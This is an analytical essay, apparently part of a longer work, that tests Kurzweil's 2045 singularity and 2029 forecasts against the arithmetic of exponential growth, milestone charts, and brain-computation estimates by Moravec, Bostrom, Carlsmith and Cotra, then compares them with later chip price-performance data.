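The essay estimates that a human brain performs 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. On this curve, $1,000 buys that much processing power around 2023, and the processing power of ten billion brains around 2049. If computing had kept growing at the formula's rate for 2000, those dates would be about 2028 and 2068. The assumption that growth speeds up therefore brings the first date forward by only about five years, but the second by almost twenty.

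### A singularity without infinity

Kurzweil uses "singularity" to mean a period in which technology changes so fast that it irreversibly transforms human life. He says that growth rates will "remain finite", and that the singularity will look like a sudden break only to people who have not enhanced their own minds.

Some readers think "singularity" is the wrong word for what Kurzweil describes. In the comments on *The Singularity Is Far*, a blog post by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, one reader objects that an exponential takes infinitely long to reach infinity. Aaronson replies that one might expect a literal singularity if bursts of exponential growth followed each other at exponentially shrinking intervals. That is right if each interval is, say, half as long as the one before. But Kurzweil claims that the intervals halve every ten years, which allows only a finite number of bursts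 before any given date and so produces no literal singularity.

A curve that stays finite has no special year, so the forecaster has to choose a threshold to date the singularity. Kurzweil sometimes writes as though the curve itself had a turning point. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he says technology is beginning to reach the "knee of the curve", where an exponential trend becomes noticeable and soon afterwards explosive.

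An exponential curve has no knee, or point where growth suddenly becomes steep. If a quantity doubles every year, a ten-year graph of it seems to turn upwards around year seven. A twenty-year graph seems to turn around year seventeen, and the first decade looks flat. On a logarithmic scale, both graphs are straight lines. Someone at any point on the curve would see a flat past and a steep future, so a writer in 1900 could have said with equal justification that the knee had just arrived.

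A particular moment can still matter if the quantity can be compared with something. Kurzweil tells of a lake whose owner goes on holiday when lily pads cover less than 1% of the water. Seven doublings later, they cover all of it. Those last doublings are special because of the size of the lake. For computers, Kurzweil uses the processing power of all human brains as the comparison.

### Twenty thousand years of progress

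Kurzweil also says that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, and that the twenty-first century will therefore bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate. The total depends on how one models the change in rate within each decade.

| Rate used for each decade | Calculation | Years of progress |
|---|---|---|
| The rate at its end | 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024) | 20,460 |
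| The rate at its start | 10 × (1 + 2 + … + 512) | 10,230 |
| A continuously rising rate | (10 ÷ ln 2) × 1,023 | about 14,800 |

Kurzweil seems to reach his figure of 20,000 years by applying the rate at the end of each decade to the whole decade, which overstates the total by more than a third. His claim that a century of progress would take only 25 years fits the same method, since 10 × 2 + 10 × 4 + 5 × 8 = 100, whereas a continuously rising rate would bring 67 years of progress in that time. The method also fits a forecast from one of his talks, which Brand's *Escape velocity* summarises as 10,000 years' worth of change in the next 90 years. It doesn't fit his forecast in The Futurist's *Reinventing humanity* (2006) that the next 20 years' worth of progress will take 14 years and the 20 after that another seven, as it would give ten years and five.

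The total depends far more on the doubling time than on the method. If the rate of progress doubled every 20 years instead of every ten, the century would bring only about 900 years of progress. Even on Kurzweil's assumptions, half the total comes in the 2090s and only about 300 years' worth before 2045.

The meaning of a "year of progress" is also unclear. Kurzweil measures the rate of progress by paradigm shifts and says that the time they take halves every decade. His examples suggest that he is measuring how long a new technology takes to spread. He says the printing press took about a century, while mobile phones and the World Wide Web took only a few years. In the book, he counts a technology as widely adopted when a quarter of the people in advanced countries use it.

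According to Communications of the ACM, radio took 50 years from 1925 to reach 90% of the population, and the web took 20 years from 1994. If adoption times had halved every decade, the web would have needed about five months. The actual drop is equivalent to a halving about every 50 years. Two technologies are a small sample, and reaching 90% of the population is a stricter test than reaching a quarter, but the gap between five months and 20 years is very large. Adoption speed is also a poor measure of progress, since a trivial product can spread faster than an important one.

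Kurzweil has used his conversion to make at least one prediction. A Nobel laureate on a panel had said that self-replicating devices built by nanotechnology were a hundred years away. Kurzweil agreed that they would take a hundred years of progress at the rate of the time, but concluded that they would arrive in 25 calendar years, or in about 2026, counting from 2001. Nobody has built one. Perhaps progress did not accelerate as he expected, or perhaps the devices need much more than a century of progress at that rate. Nobody can tell which explanation is right without a unit for measuring progress.

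Kurzweil has not revised his figure of 20,000 years in response, and it appears again in *celebrating* (2020), a selection of his essays for the book's fifteenth anniversary.

### The chart of milestones

Kurzweil supports his claim that acceleration began long before computers with a chart called "Countdown to Singularity", which plots major events from the origin of life to the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one, both on logarithmic scales. About two billion years separate the origin of life from the first complex cells, but only 14 years separate the personal computer from the web. The points lie close to a straight line, which Kurzweil takes as a sign that acceleration has continued from biology into technology.

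The line slopes at roughly 45 degrees, so each interval is a roughly constant fraction of the time that was left until the present. This is a hyperbolic pattern, in which infinitely many events crowd together before a fixed date. Here that date is the year the chart counts back from, so the chart taken literally implies a singularity at about 2005. Counting back from 2045 instead would visibly move only the last few points, because 40 years is negligible compared with the age of earlier events such as the first mammals. The chart therefore provides no basis for choosing 2045 over any other year within several decades of its publication.

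The line also doesn't match a rate of progress that doubles every decade. If the rate had doubled every decade for the past thousand years, events at the start of that period would have been 2^100 times as far apart as they are now, which is far longer than the age of the universe. Kurzweil could reply that the doubling time used to be longer, since he says the acceleration is itself accelerating, but then the chart is not evidence for a doubling time of ten years.

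Critics have mostly attacked Kurzweil's choice of events, which the biologist P. Z. Myers and others have called arbitrary. Kurzweil counts the computer and the personal computer as two events, but the whole class of mammals as only one. Dividing recent history more finely than ancient history makes events appear to speed up.

The axes make this problem worse. The next event on the chart always comes before the present, so an interval can never be longer than the time back to the event that began it, and no point can lie above the diagonal. If someone picks three events from 10 to 100 years ago, three from 100 to 1,000 years ago, and so on back to the origin of life, all evenly spaced on the logarithmic scale, every interval will be 54% of the time back to the event that began it. The chart will then show a straight line, whatever happened in history.

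In the book, Kurzweil anticipates the charge that he chose events to suit his theory. He combines 15 lists of key events, including ones from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The line gets thicker because the sources disagree about dates and about what counts as an event, but the trend remains. This is a good answer to the charge, but it does not address a bias that all the compilers might share. They all lived recently, had much better records of recent times, and probably cared more about recent events.

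The lists are also less independent than they look. The chart's legend attributes two of the 15 to Modis, who had gathered much of the data. Modis has since explained that he added the dates to one list, that another consisted of his own guesses, and that the remaining lists heavily influenced both.

Some of the acceleration is surely real, since human life changed more between 1800 and 2000 than between 40,000 and 39,800 years ago. But a chart of this kind cannot show how large the acceleration is or what sort of curve it follows.

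### Modis and the slowdown

Modis uses much the same milestones as Kurzweil but thinks that change will soon slow down. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* describes his method. He treats all milestones as equally important and calculates the complexity of each by dividing its importance by the time until the next one. A milestone with a ten-year gap after it therefore counts for ten times as much complexity as one with a hundred-year gap. He then adds up the complexity and plots it against each milestone's place in the sequence rather than its date. The result could be the first half of a logistic curve or the approach to a singularity, and Modis prefers the logistic.

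The exponential and logistic readings predict different dates. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, an update some twenty years after his first forecast, Modis reports that the exponential trend predicted new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, but he sees none. The logistic curve put the next milestone at about 2033, and he suggested it might be a group of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering.

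The trend that Modis calls exponential is exponential in the number of milestones. In calendar time, the gaps between milestones shrink from seven years to three and keep shrinking, so infinitely many milestones would have to arrive by some time in the 2020s. Modis (2012) pointed out that if the pattern continued, 2025 alone would have more milestones than the whole twentieth century. That did not happen, so a literal extension of the pattern has failed. This does not refute Kurzweil's own forecast, because he expects growth rates to stay finite.

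Modis's forecast has also been off. Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, counts AI as the latest milestone, comparable in importance to the internet. AI arrived at least eight years earlier than his logistic curve predicted, and he now expects the next milestone around 2050–2052. He also chooses the milestones himself. Someone else might have accepted the smartphone for 2008 and gene editing for 2015, and concluded that the exponential forecast was accurate.

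Modis (2026) argues that the complexity of society may be at a historical peak. He fits a bell-shaped curve to milestones from fire to AI and compares it with the rise and fall of population growth, reasoning that more people produce more innovation. But he expects the slowdown to begin soon, so the milestones so far come almost entirely from the rising side of the curve and are weak evidence of where it peaks.

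### How Kurzweil reaches 2045

The year 2045 comes from the price of computing, and the milestones play no part in it. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs the calculation from the book:

1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10^17 calculations per second.
2. The world will then spend about $10^12 a year on computation, enough for a billion purchases of $1,000. Each year's new computers will therefore add at least 10^26 calculations per second.
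3. All human brains together perform about 10^26 calculations per second, so each year's new computers will match them.
4. Kurzweil does not consider this a profound enough change to be the singularity.
5. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10^26 calculations per second. Each year's new computers will then have a billion times the capacity of all human brains, and this he does call the singularity.

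Kurzweil gives no reason why a billion times is the right threshold. AI Impacts accepts that the number might mark a point by which something disruptive should have happened. But it is unclear why matching the whole human race every year in the early 2030s would not already be disruptive. If it would be, the same calculation puts the singularity more than ten years earlier.

The calculation also depends on computing improving much faster than it did when Kurzweil wrote. Price-performance would have to double every five months to get from 10^17 calculations per second for $1,000 in about 2032 to 10^26 in 2045. Even starting from Kurzweil's most optimistic figure for the early 2030s, which is a thousand times higher, it would have to double every eight months. At the doubling time of about a year that he gave in 2005, $1,000 would buy 10^26 calculations per second sometime between 2052 and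 2062. A singularity in 2045 therefore depends on the growth rate continuing to rise, and on growing investment in computing to keep speeding up its improvement.

AI Impacts also finds smaller gaps. Kurzweil compares one year's output of new computers with all existing brains, when he should count all existing computers. This probably matters little if computers last only a few years. He also cites machines' advantages over brains, such as accuracy, without showing that they outweigh the disadvantages. Software is a more serious problem. Kurzweil agrees that hardware is not enough, and expects researchers to find the software by studying the brain. He says their understanding of the brain is growing exponentially, but he does not compare this growth with how much they need to understand, so his argument does not show that the software will be ready when the hardware is.

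Kurzweil still predicts the singularity for 2045, but he now expects a smaller increase in intelligence by then. PC Gamer's *Google's AI visionary says we'll expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045* reports from an interview about his new book, *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), that he stands by both 2029 and 2045. Futurism's *Ray Kurzweil claims singularity will happen by 2045* had earlier quoted him as saying that people would multiply their effective intelligence a billionfold by then. Penguin, the new book's publisher, puts the increase at a millionfold. At the growth rates his 2045 calculation needs, a target a thousand times lower should come four to seven years sooner. The unchanged date suggests that he did not recalculate it.

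Kurzweil continues to defend the trend itself. In a statement collected in *Ray Kurzweil*, an online compilation of his remarks from 2022 to 2025, he says that the computation a given sum can buy has grown 75-quadrillion-fold since 1939, through war and peace. This impressive record supports his view that new kinds of hardware have kept the curve going. It averages one doubling every year and a half, but an average over some 85 years does not show whether the doublings have been getting faster, as his 2045 forecast requires.

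### Aaronson's objection

Aaronson thinks Kurzweil's real mistake is his optimism. In *The Singularity Is Far*, he accepts that the technologies are compatible with the laws of physics, that people should want them, and that Kurzweil knows exponential growth eventually levels off. But he sees progress as "a few fragile and improbable victories" over malice, stupidity and greed, rather than as a steady advance with occasional setbacks. Many ancient civilisations collapsed, and the next collapse could be worldwide.

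Kurzweil can answer that the Great Depression and the Second World War barely disturbed his computing curve. This is good evidence that progress can survive disasters of that size, but much weaker evidence about larger ones, because only a civilisation that has avoided collapse could observe an unbroken curve. Still, Aaronson's objection mainly concerns the chance that civilisation will avoid collapse. Someone could agree with him about that chance and still accept 2045 as the date if civilisation survives.

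Aaronson's other arguments bear more directly on the date. He thinks progress in transport and energy has slowed, which counts against a law that covers all of technology. He also doubts that anyone can estimate how long a problem like human-level AI will take while much easier questions remain open. He notes that before mathematicians proved Fermat's Last Theorem, even the best of them could say little about how far away a proof was.

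Yet Aaronson guesses that human-level AI will take "many more centuries or millennia", and AI's progress since then makes this look much too long. In the comments at the time, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky warned him against mistaking his ignorance of how to build such a machine for knowledge that it was far away. Yudkowsky doesn't think Moore's law can date AI either. He says powered flight still looked fifty years away or impossible when it was only five years away.

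## Dating machine intelligence by comparing computers with the brain

Moravec, Bostrom and Kurzweil all dated human-level AI in much the same way. They estimated how many operations per second (ops) a human brain performs, then extrapolated the past growth of computer power to find the year when a machine would match the brain. The brain estimate is the threshold in the extrapolation formula, and the doubling time comes from the history of computing.

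### How many operations a brain performs

Neurons don't execute instructions, so nobody can measure a brain's ops directly. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Besides detecting light, the retina picks out edges and movement, and robot-vision programs do the same job. This gave him a conversion rate between nerve tissue and computing:

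1. The retina makes about a million edge and motion detections per image, and handles about ten images a second.
2. A program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 100 × 1,000,000 × 10, or 10^9 ops.
3. The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so matching the brain takes about 10^14 ops.

The first two steps rest on programs that worked, but the third assumes that the brain does about as much useful computing per cubic centimetre as the retina. The choice to scale by volume greatly affects the result. Moravec put the retina at 100 million neurons and the brain at 100 billion, so scaling by neuron count would give only 10^12 ops.

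In his short memoir *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec explains that his first estimate, written up in 1974, compared switching in the brain with switching in circuits and came to 10^12. In the 1980s he scaled from the retina to the brain by neuron count and got 10^13. He later scaled by volume instead, because brain neurons tend to be much larger than retinal ones. Overall, his figure rose a hundredfold in about 25 years.

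Moravec used the chess computer Deep Blue to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its special chips did the work of a general-purpose computer running at 3 × 10^12 ops, about a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for a brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about that fraction of his brainpower to chess. But he had no separate evidence for the fraction, so the match with his estimate is a weak test.

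Bostrom instead estimated the brain's computing power by counting signals. He multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses (connections) per neuron, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal. The product is 2.5 × 10^17 bits per second, which he treated as operations and rounded to 10^17 ops. He considered this close to an upper bound, because large groups of neurons often fire together to make a signal stand out from the noise, and a program could replace such a group with something simpler. Moravec's lower figure depends on making such replacements throughout the brain, with efficient programs that each imitate about a thousand neurons.

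Kurzweil used the same method as Bostrom but assumed 10^11 neurons, 1,000 connections per neuron, and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 operations per second.

Bostrom's unrounded figure is 2,500 times Moravec's, a gap of about eleven doublings. If computing power doubles every 12 to 18 months, computers would reach the two figures 11 to 17 years apart. The gap would be wider if machines had to copy the electrical behaviour of individual neurons in detail. In a 2005 postscript, Bostrom scaled up the Blue Brain project, which aimed to simulate 10,000 neurons in real time on a machine running at 2.3 × 10^13 ops, to get about 2 × 10^19 ops for a brain. Scaling to all 10^11 neurons would give ten times as much, so he was presumably counting only the neocortex, the brain's outer layer.

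### How fast computers improve

The doubling times of 12 and 18 months come from Moore's law. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, noted in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he predicted that it would double every two years from then on. Moore's predictions were about density, but forecasters need figures for speed or price. For decades the difference hardly mattered, because smaller transistors also switch faster and cost less. Bostrom proposed using "Moore's law" to mean growth in computing power per inflation-adjusted dollar, since engineers might increase that without shrinking transistors.

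Kurzweil traced that quantity back to 1900 by plotting 49 machines, starting with the calculators used in the US census. It grew through all five of his paradigms, and Moore's law describes only the last of them. The growth also sped up, reaching a doubling every year by 2001.

Moravec drew a similar graph and saw the same acceleration. He reported a thousandfold gain between 1900 and 1940, or a doubling about every four years, and a millionfold gain between 1940 and 1980, or a doubling every two years. The doubling time then fell to 18 months in the 1980s and 12 months in the late 1990s, and he thought it might well shrink further.

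Moravec knew that engineers kept predicting the end of this growth, and he answered with an example from the mid-1970s. The smallest details on a chip then measured about 3 micrometres, and experienced engineers published long lists of reasons why these details could not get much smaller. Within a few years the industry had overcome all of these problems, often with methods that already existed in research laboratories. The episode is a reason to discount the next such list, though it can't show that the next problems are solvable.

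Chips kept improving, but the one-year doubling time didn't last. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in computing, found that the performance per dollar of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI, doubled every 2.46 years, or every 2.07 years for GPU models used in machine learning. A later Epoch AI analysis of the AI chips that companies bought from 2023 to 2025 found a doubling time of 1.7 years, with a 90% range of 1.4 to 2.3. Kurzweil's formula implies a doubling time of about 11 months by 2025.

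The newer figure is also an average of very uneven growth over a short period. Price-performance grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Extrapolating from either part of the period would have given a badly wrong estimate for the other.

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) measures the chips' speed and price from the mid-2000s to 2025. Speed doubled every 1.43 years for 16-bit calculations and every 1.67 years for 32-bit ones, but release prices also doubled about every five years. Performance per dollar therefore doubled roughly every 2.0 years for 16-bit calculations and every 2.5 years for 32-bit ones. These figures are close to Epoch AI's earlier ones and to the pace Moravec gives for 1940 to 1980. In hindsight, the 1990s, when he and Kurzweil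 saw progress accelerating, look like an unusually fast decade.

Some of the recent gains also come from using fewer bits for each number, which lets a chip do more calculations per second. Chipmakers have already gone from 32 bits to 16, 8 and 4, so these gains must run out. Del Sozzo and colleagues criticise popular claims of faster progress for mixing these formats, which nearly doubles the apparent rate. Epoch AI's figure for 2023 to 2025 avoids most of this problem because it multiplies the number of operations by the number of bits.

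### Bostrom's dates and the supercomputers

Bostrom started from the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, which ran at 1.5 × 10^12 ops. The lower threshold of 10^14 ops is 67 times higher, or about 6.1 doublings, and the upper threshold of 10^17 is about 16 doublings away. The table reworks his dates and adds the machines that passed each threshold. The speeds for Summit and Fugaku come from the TOP500 list, which ranks supercomputers by a standard test using 64-bit numbers.

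| Threshold | Doublings needed | Date at 12 months per doubling | Date at 18 months per doubling | Bostrom's dates | Supercomputer that passed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 ops | 6.1 | Early 2004 | Early 2007 | 2004 to 2008 | Blue Gene/L, 2005 |
| 10^17 ops | 16.0 | End of 2013 | End of 2021 | 2015 to 2024 | Summit, 2018 |
| 2.5 × 10^17 ops | 17.3 | Spring 2015 | End of 2023 | None given | Fugaku, 2020 |

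Bostrom's dates of 2015 and 2024 fit his unrounded figure of 2.5 × 10^17 ops almost exactly but don't quite follow from the rounded 10^17, so he probably used the unrounded one. The forecast was right on either figure, because supercomputers passed both thresholds within the ranges he gave.

This is an impressive result for a forecast that reached more than 20 years ahead, and Bostrom himself would not have counted on it. He thought Moore's law had little predictive power beyond about fifteen years, or past 2012, though he wrote that computers might well continue to double in speed after that. Forecasters looking further ahead would have to ask what was physically possible, which would not tell them when anyone would build it. The whole range from 2015 to 2024 therefore assumes that Moore's law continues to hold after the point where he had told readers not to rely on it.

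The supercomputer record supports his caution about the rate. The top speed doubled about every 13 months from 1997 to 2005 and every 17 months from 2005 to 2018. It doubled about every 26 months between June 2020, when Fugaku led the list, and November 2024, when El Capitan led with 1.7 × 10^18 ops. Kurzweil expected a supercomputer to reach his own threshold of 2 × 10^16 ops by 2010, but Tianhe-2 reached it in 2013.

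Governments also spent more on the later machines. The ones Bostrom mentions cost $85 million and $94 million, while El Capitan cost about $600 million. He saw this problem in 2000 and added that the relevant measure was how much computing power a fixed sum, such as $100 million, could buy.

Blue Gene/L passed the forecast's lower threshold for computing power in 2005, but Bostrom reported no major breakthrough in general AI in his postscripts of that year and of 2008. He had warned that AI researchers might get machines of this power up to ten years later than the owners of the best supercomputers. However, comparing computers with the brain by operations per second doesn't show what software the researchers would run on those machines.

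### A brain's worth of computing for $1,000

Moravec did not expect anyone to use a twenty-million-dollar supercomputer as an artificial person when millions of people could already do the same work. He therefore estimated when 10^14 ops would cost about $1,000, and arrived at the 2020s. His forecast from the mid-1980s had been 10^13 ops for $10,000 by 2020 or 2030. The newer target required a hundred times as much computing power per dollar, but computer prices had fallen so fast in the meantime that the date hardly moved.

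Kurzweil's formula gave 2023 for his higher threshold of 2 × 10^16 operations per second. Elsewhere in the same essay he gave the date as "around 2020", and he repeated that date in *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (Scientific American, 2008).

Nvidia's RTX 5080 graphics card, which went on sale in January 2025 for $999, is a convenient test. NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5080* advertises 1,801 trillion AI operations per second without stating the precision. HMC-Tech's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5080 Specs* lists this as the speed for "sparse" 4-bit numbers, which can take only 16 values, and gives 56 trillion for ordinary 32-bit numbers. "Sparse" means that at least two of every four numbers are zero, so the chip can skip them, which doubles its speed.

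The table shows the factor by which the computing power that $1,000 buys falls short of 2 × 10^16 ops. The last column uses a US price of $2,200, which TechRadar's *Nvidia RTX 5080 Super rumor suggests it's now delayed* (2026) reports for October 2026.

| Precision | Ops of one card | Shortfall at the launch price | Shortfall at the price of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 5.6 × 10^13 | 355-fold | 780-fold |
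| 4-bit | 9.0 × 10^14 | 22-fold | 49-fold |
| 4-bit, sparse | 1.8 × 10^15 | 11-fold | 24-fold |

Kurzweil's claim fails on every line. The choice of graphics card makes little difference, since the four models in PC Gamer's *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5080* all deliver between 1.7 and 1.9 × 10^15 sparse 4-bit operations per second per $1,000 at launch prices. Data-centre chips are no better value. Epoch AI's figures put the average one at about 3.5 × 10^14 4-bit operations per second per $1,000 by the end of 2025.

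The 4-bit lines are the fairer comparison, because Kurzweil assumed that from 2000 computers would do mostly simple neural-network calculations, at least a hundred times cheaper than conventional ones, and Bostrom allowed only 5 bits for a signal between neurons. Kurzweil also meant dollars of constant value. American prices have risen by more than 80% since 2001, so adjusting for inflation cuts each shortfall almost in half. But chipmakers count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as two operations, while Kurzweil's estimate counts one calculation per signal, which has the opposite effect.

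If price-performance keeps doubling every 1.7 years, an 11-fold shortfall at the start of 2025 would close in about 2031. The shortfall for 32-bit numbers, where the doubling time is 2.46 years, would close in the mid-2040s. So Kurzweil was about a decade too early on the most favourable count.

Graphics cards became more expensive in 2026, whereas these forecasts rely on computing getting cheaper. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5080 prices hit $2,000* found the cheapest RTX 5080 from a reputable American seller at twice its launch price, and TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) reports a rise of 35% across graphics cards in three months. The main cause is a shortage of memory chips, which may be temporary, as manufacturers shift production to AI data centres. Kurzweil expected demand for computing to speed up progress, but for now it has raised prices, and a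 thousand dollars buys less than half as much of the same hardware as it did in early 2025.

Moravec's forecast has done better. At its launch price, the card ran at about nine times his 10^14 operations per second with 4-bit numbers and just over half that target with 32-bit numbers. But he also thought a brain would need about 10^14 bytes of memory, and the card has 16 billion, about one six-thousandth of that. He and Bostrom had both observed that computers had about one byte of memory for each operation per second, and Bostrom concluded that speed was the measure to track. That ratio no longer holds. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the memory attached to Nvidia's data-centre chips doubles only about every 3.3 years, while the chips' speed doubles in half that time.

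### Where the software was to come from

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI and Moravec's adviser, believed that the computers of the 1970s were already powerful enough. He joked that the field lacked two Newtons and three Einsteins. Moravec thought it lacked hardware, and the history of AI budgets supported him. Computers became far cheaper between the 1960s and 1990, but the budgets shrank just as fast, so researchers' machines stayed at about 10^6 ops, which he compared to the brainpower of an insect. When faster machines arrived in the 1990s, programs began to read text, recognise speech and steer cars across the country.

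Bostrom used this history to argue that the failures of early AI were no evidence against later success. He thought engineers could base the software on the brain without fully understanding it. They would only need to learn its basic principles well enough to build something that learned in the same way. His "wild guess" was that this would take about fifteen years, until 2012.

Bostrom suggested that the brain might use as few as two or three learning rules. When researchers rerouted nerves in newborn ferrets, the part of the brain that normally handles sound became sensitive to visual features. People who have been blind from an early age use their visual cortex to read Braille. If one piece of cortex can take over the work of another, most of its organisation probably comes from learning. This is much weaker evidence about how long it will take to discover the rules than about how many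 there are. To support the figure of fifteen years, Bostrom cited the progress of computational neuroscience over the previous fifteen and new tools such as better scanners and electrodes that record from many neurons at once.

Kurzweil also expected the software to come from studying the brain. According to AI Impacts' reconstruction of his argument, the resolution of brain scanners and the size of brain databases were both doubling every year, and working models followed soon after the data.

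Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft who had also founded a brain research institute, disputed this step with the computer scientist Mark Greaves in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011). They granted that the hardware might arrive, but argued that software on that scale would need a scientific understanding of human cognition, which does not grow exponentially. As researchers go deeper into a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories. Allen and Greaves called this the "complexity brake". They added that evolution has shaped each structure in the brain for a particular job, whereas a chip has billions of identical transistors. They expected that people would still be wondering at the end of the century whether the singularity was near.

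Kurzweil replied within days, in *Don't Underestimate the Singularity*. He said the brain could not be as intricate as Allen claimed, because its design has to fit into the genome. He estimated that the genome contains about 50 million bytes once repetition is removed, and that roughly half of this concerns the brain. He argued that this is far too little to specify trillions of connections one by one, so the brain must consist largely of repeated patterns that learning then adjusts. Moravec had made a similar point in 1998, when he wrote that humans have 100 billion neurons but only a few billion bits of genome. Kurzweil also accused Allen of "scientist's pessimism", meaning that people absorbed in the next problem cannot imagine the tenth one solved.

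The genome argument is a good reply to the claim that every circuit has its own design, but it is a weaker reply to the complexity brake. A short set of instructions can produce a system that takes generations to understand, and turning genes into a brain depends heavily on living cells. Allen and Greaves, however, offered historical impressions and did not measure how neuroscience slows down. AI Impacts thought that settling the dispute would require better measures of progress in neuroscience and a better idea of how much that progress mattered to AI.

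### What large trained networks changed

Understanding how the brain works turned out to matter much less for building AI than either side had assumed. The AI systems of the 2020s are artificial neural networks with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Engineers choose a general layout and a learning rule, and the network acquires its abilities from data. In a language model, the training program hides the next word of a text, compares the network's guess with the real word, and changes every weight slightly to make the right answer more likely. It does this trillions of times. Engineers can build such a network without knowing how a brain understands a sentence, and researchers only partly understand how the finished network does it.

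The learning rule is backpropagation, which works out how much each weight contributed to an error. Bostrom considered it in 1997 but set it aside because it scaled badly beyond a few thousand neurons and he did not see where it would get detailed feedback outside narrow tasks. Faster hardware and better network designs later allowed it to scale, and predicting text provided the feedback, because the text itself contains the answers. Bostrom was wrong about backpropagation, but his broader guess that a few simple learning rules and plenty of data might be enough has held up well.

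The complexity brake may still describe neuroscience fairly. But Allen and Greaves thought advanced AI would require an understanding of cognition, and engineers have made rapid progress without that understanding. Kurzweil was also wrong about how AI would advance, but he came closer when he noted in his reply that IBM's Watson, which had just beaten two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, got its knowledge by reading millions of pages of ordinary text.

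Training also means that a forecaster has to estimate the total number of operations needed to create a network, which is usually enormous, as well as the number per second needed to run it. Moravec predicted in 1998 that large computers "at the factory" would process the training data, and that manufacturers would copy the results into many smaller machines. Such copying undercuts his argument that nobody would spend millions of dollars on imitating one person, since the developer pays for the training once and can then run any number of copies.

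In the 2020 report *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, compared several methods of estimating the answer. These included Bostrom's count of signals, Moravec's scaling up from a part of the brain that engineers can imitate, and the physical limits on what a brain can compute with the energy it uses. He judged it more likely than not that 10^15 operations per second would be enough, given the right software, and gave a probability of less than 10% to needing more than 10^21.

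Much of the difference from Bostrom comes from the assumed firing rate of neurons. Carlsmith took the average neuron to fire between 0.1 and 1 times a second, while Bostrom had assumed 100. Putting Carlsmith's range into Bostrom's calculation gives 2.5 × 10^14 to 2.5 × 10^15 ops. On Carlsmith's central figure, the $1,000 RTX 5080 matched the brain in sparse 4-bit computing in 2025, so Kurzweil's date would have been nearly right. With 32-bit numbers, the card would still fall short by a factor of 18. Whether the $1,000 forecast was right therefore depends about as much on neuroscience and number formats as on the price of chips.

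Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague, used his estimate in *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), a draft report on when somebody could afford to *train* a transformative AI. By this she meant software with an effect on the world comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution, which is a different target from human-level AI. She considered several biological comparisons for the amount of training:

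- A person takes in about 10^9 seconds of experience by the age of 30 or so. At 10^15 ops, that is 10^24 operations.
- Evolution had to produce the human brain in the first place. Cotra put the computation in all the nervous systems along the way at about 10^41 operations.
- Her other estimates lie mostly between these two. Several of them ask how much data a network about as powerful as a brain would need, judging by existing networks. The answer depends on how long the system must act before anyone can tell whether it has acted well, which might be seconds or years.

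Cotra spread her probability over these possibilities. She then projected the price of computing, the efficiency of training methods and the most anyone would spend on a single system. Together, these gave a median date of about 2050.

The range of thresholds is much wider than in the older calculations. Going from 10^24 to 10^41 takes 56 doublings, or 140 years at the rate she assumed for hardware prices, with computing per dollar doubling every 2.5 years. Better methods and bigger budgets shorten that time, but the date still depends heavily on how much weight each comparison gets.

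OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, provided a test of the comparison with a human upbringing. Outside estimates put its training at about 2 × 10^25 operations, some twenty times the figure for an upbringing. GPT-4 was very capable but did not transform the world on the scale Cotra had in mind, so at least with the methods of that time, a machine needed far more computation than a child does.

Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argued that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that we can learn almost nothing about how much one needs from how much the other needs. He pointed to Moravec, who had used similar reasoning to predict dates that passed without the predicted AI. The objection is strong against forecasts that AI will arrive when computers match the brain's computing power. It is weaker against treating that power as a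 rough upper limit, because the brain is a physical system that manages with that much. Even then, the limit applies only to the computation needed to run a mind, not to the computation needed to find the right program.

In 2022 Cotra moved her median forecast from about 2050 to about 2040. She had come to think that AI would only need to automate AI research to bring about the rest, and that training on tasks with quick feedback might go further than she had assumed. Later measurements also supported an earlier date. She had expected better methods to halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years, but Anson Ho and colleagues found in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that it had been halving about every eight months. Moravec, Bostrom and Kurzweil left better methods out of their calculations, though at that rate they lower the cost of a given result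 more over a decade than falling chip prices do.

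## The forecast of human-level AI by 2029

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil used the Turing test as his measure of human-level AI. A machine passes the test if it can pass for a person in a typed conversation, and he predicted that a computer would do so by 2029. The Russian state news agency RIA Novosti quotes him in a profile, *Ученый-гений предсказал точную дату конца человечества* (2026), as saying that Stanford held a conference of a thousand people to discuss the date, and that the attendees thought it would take a hundred years rather than thirty.

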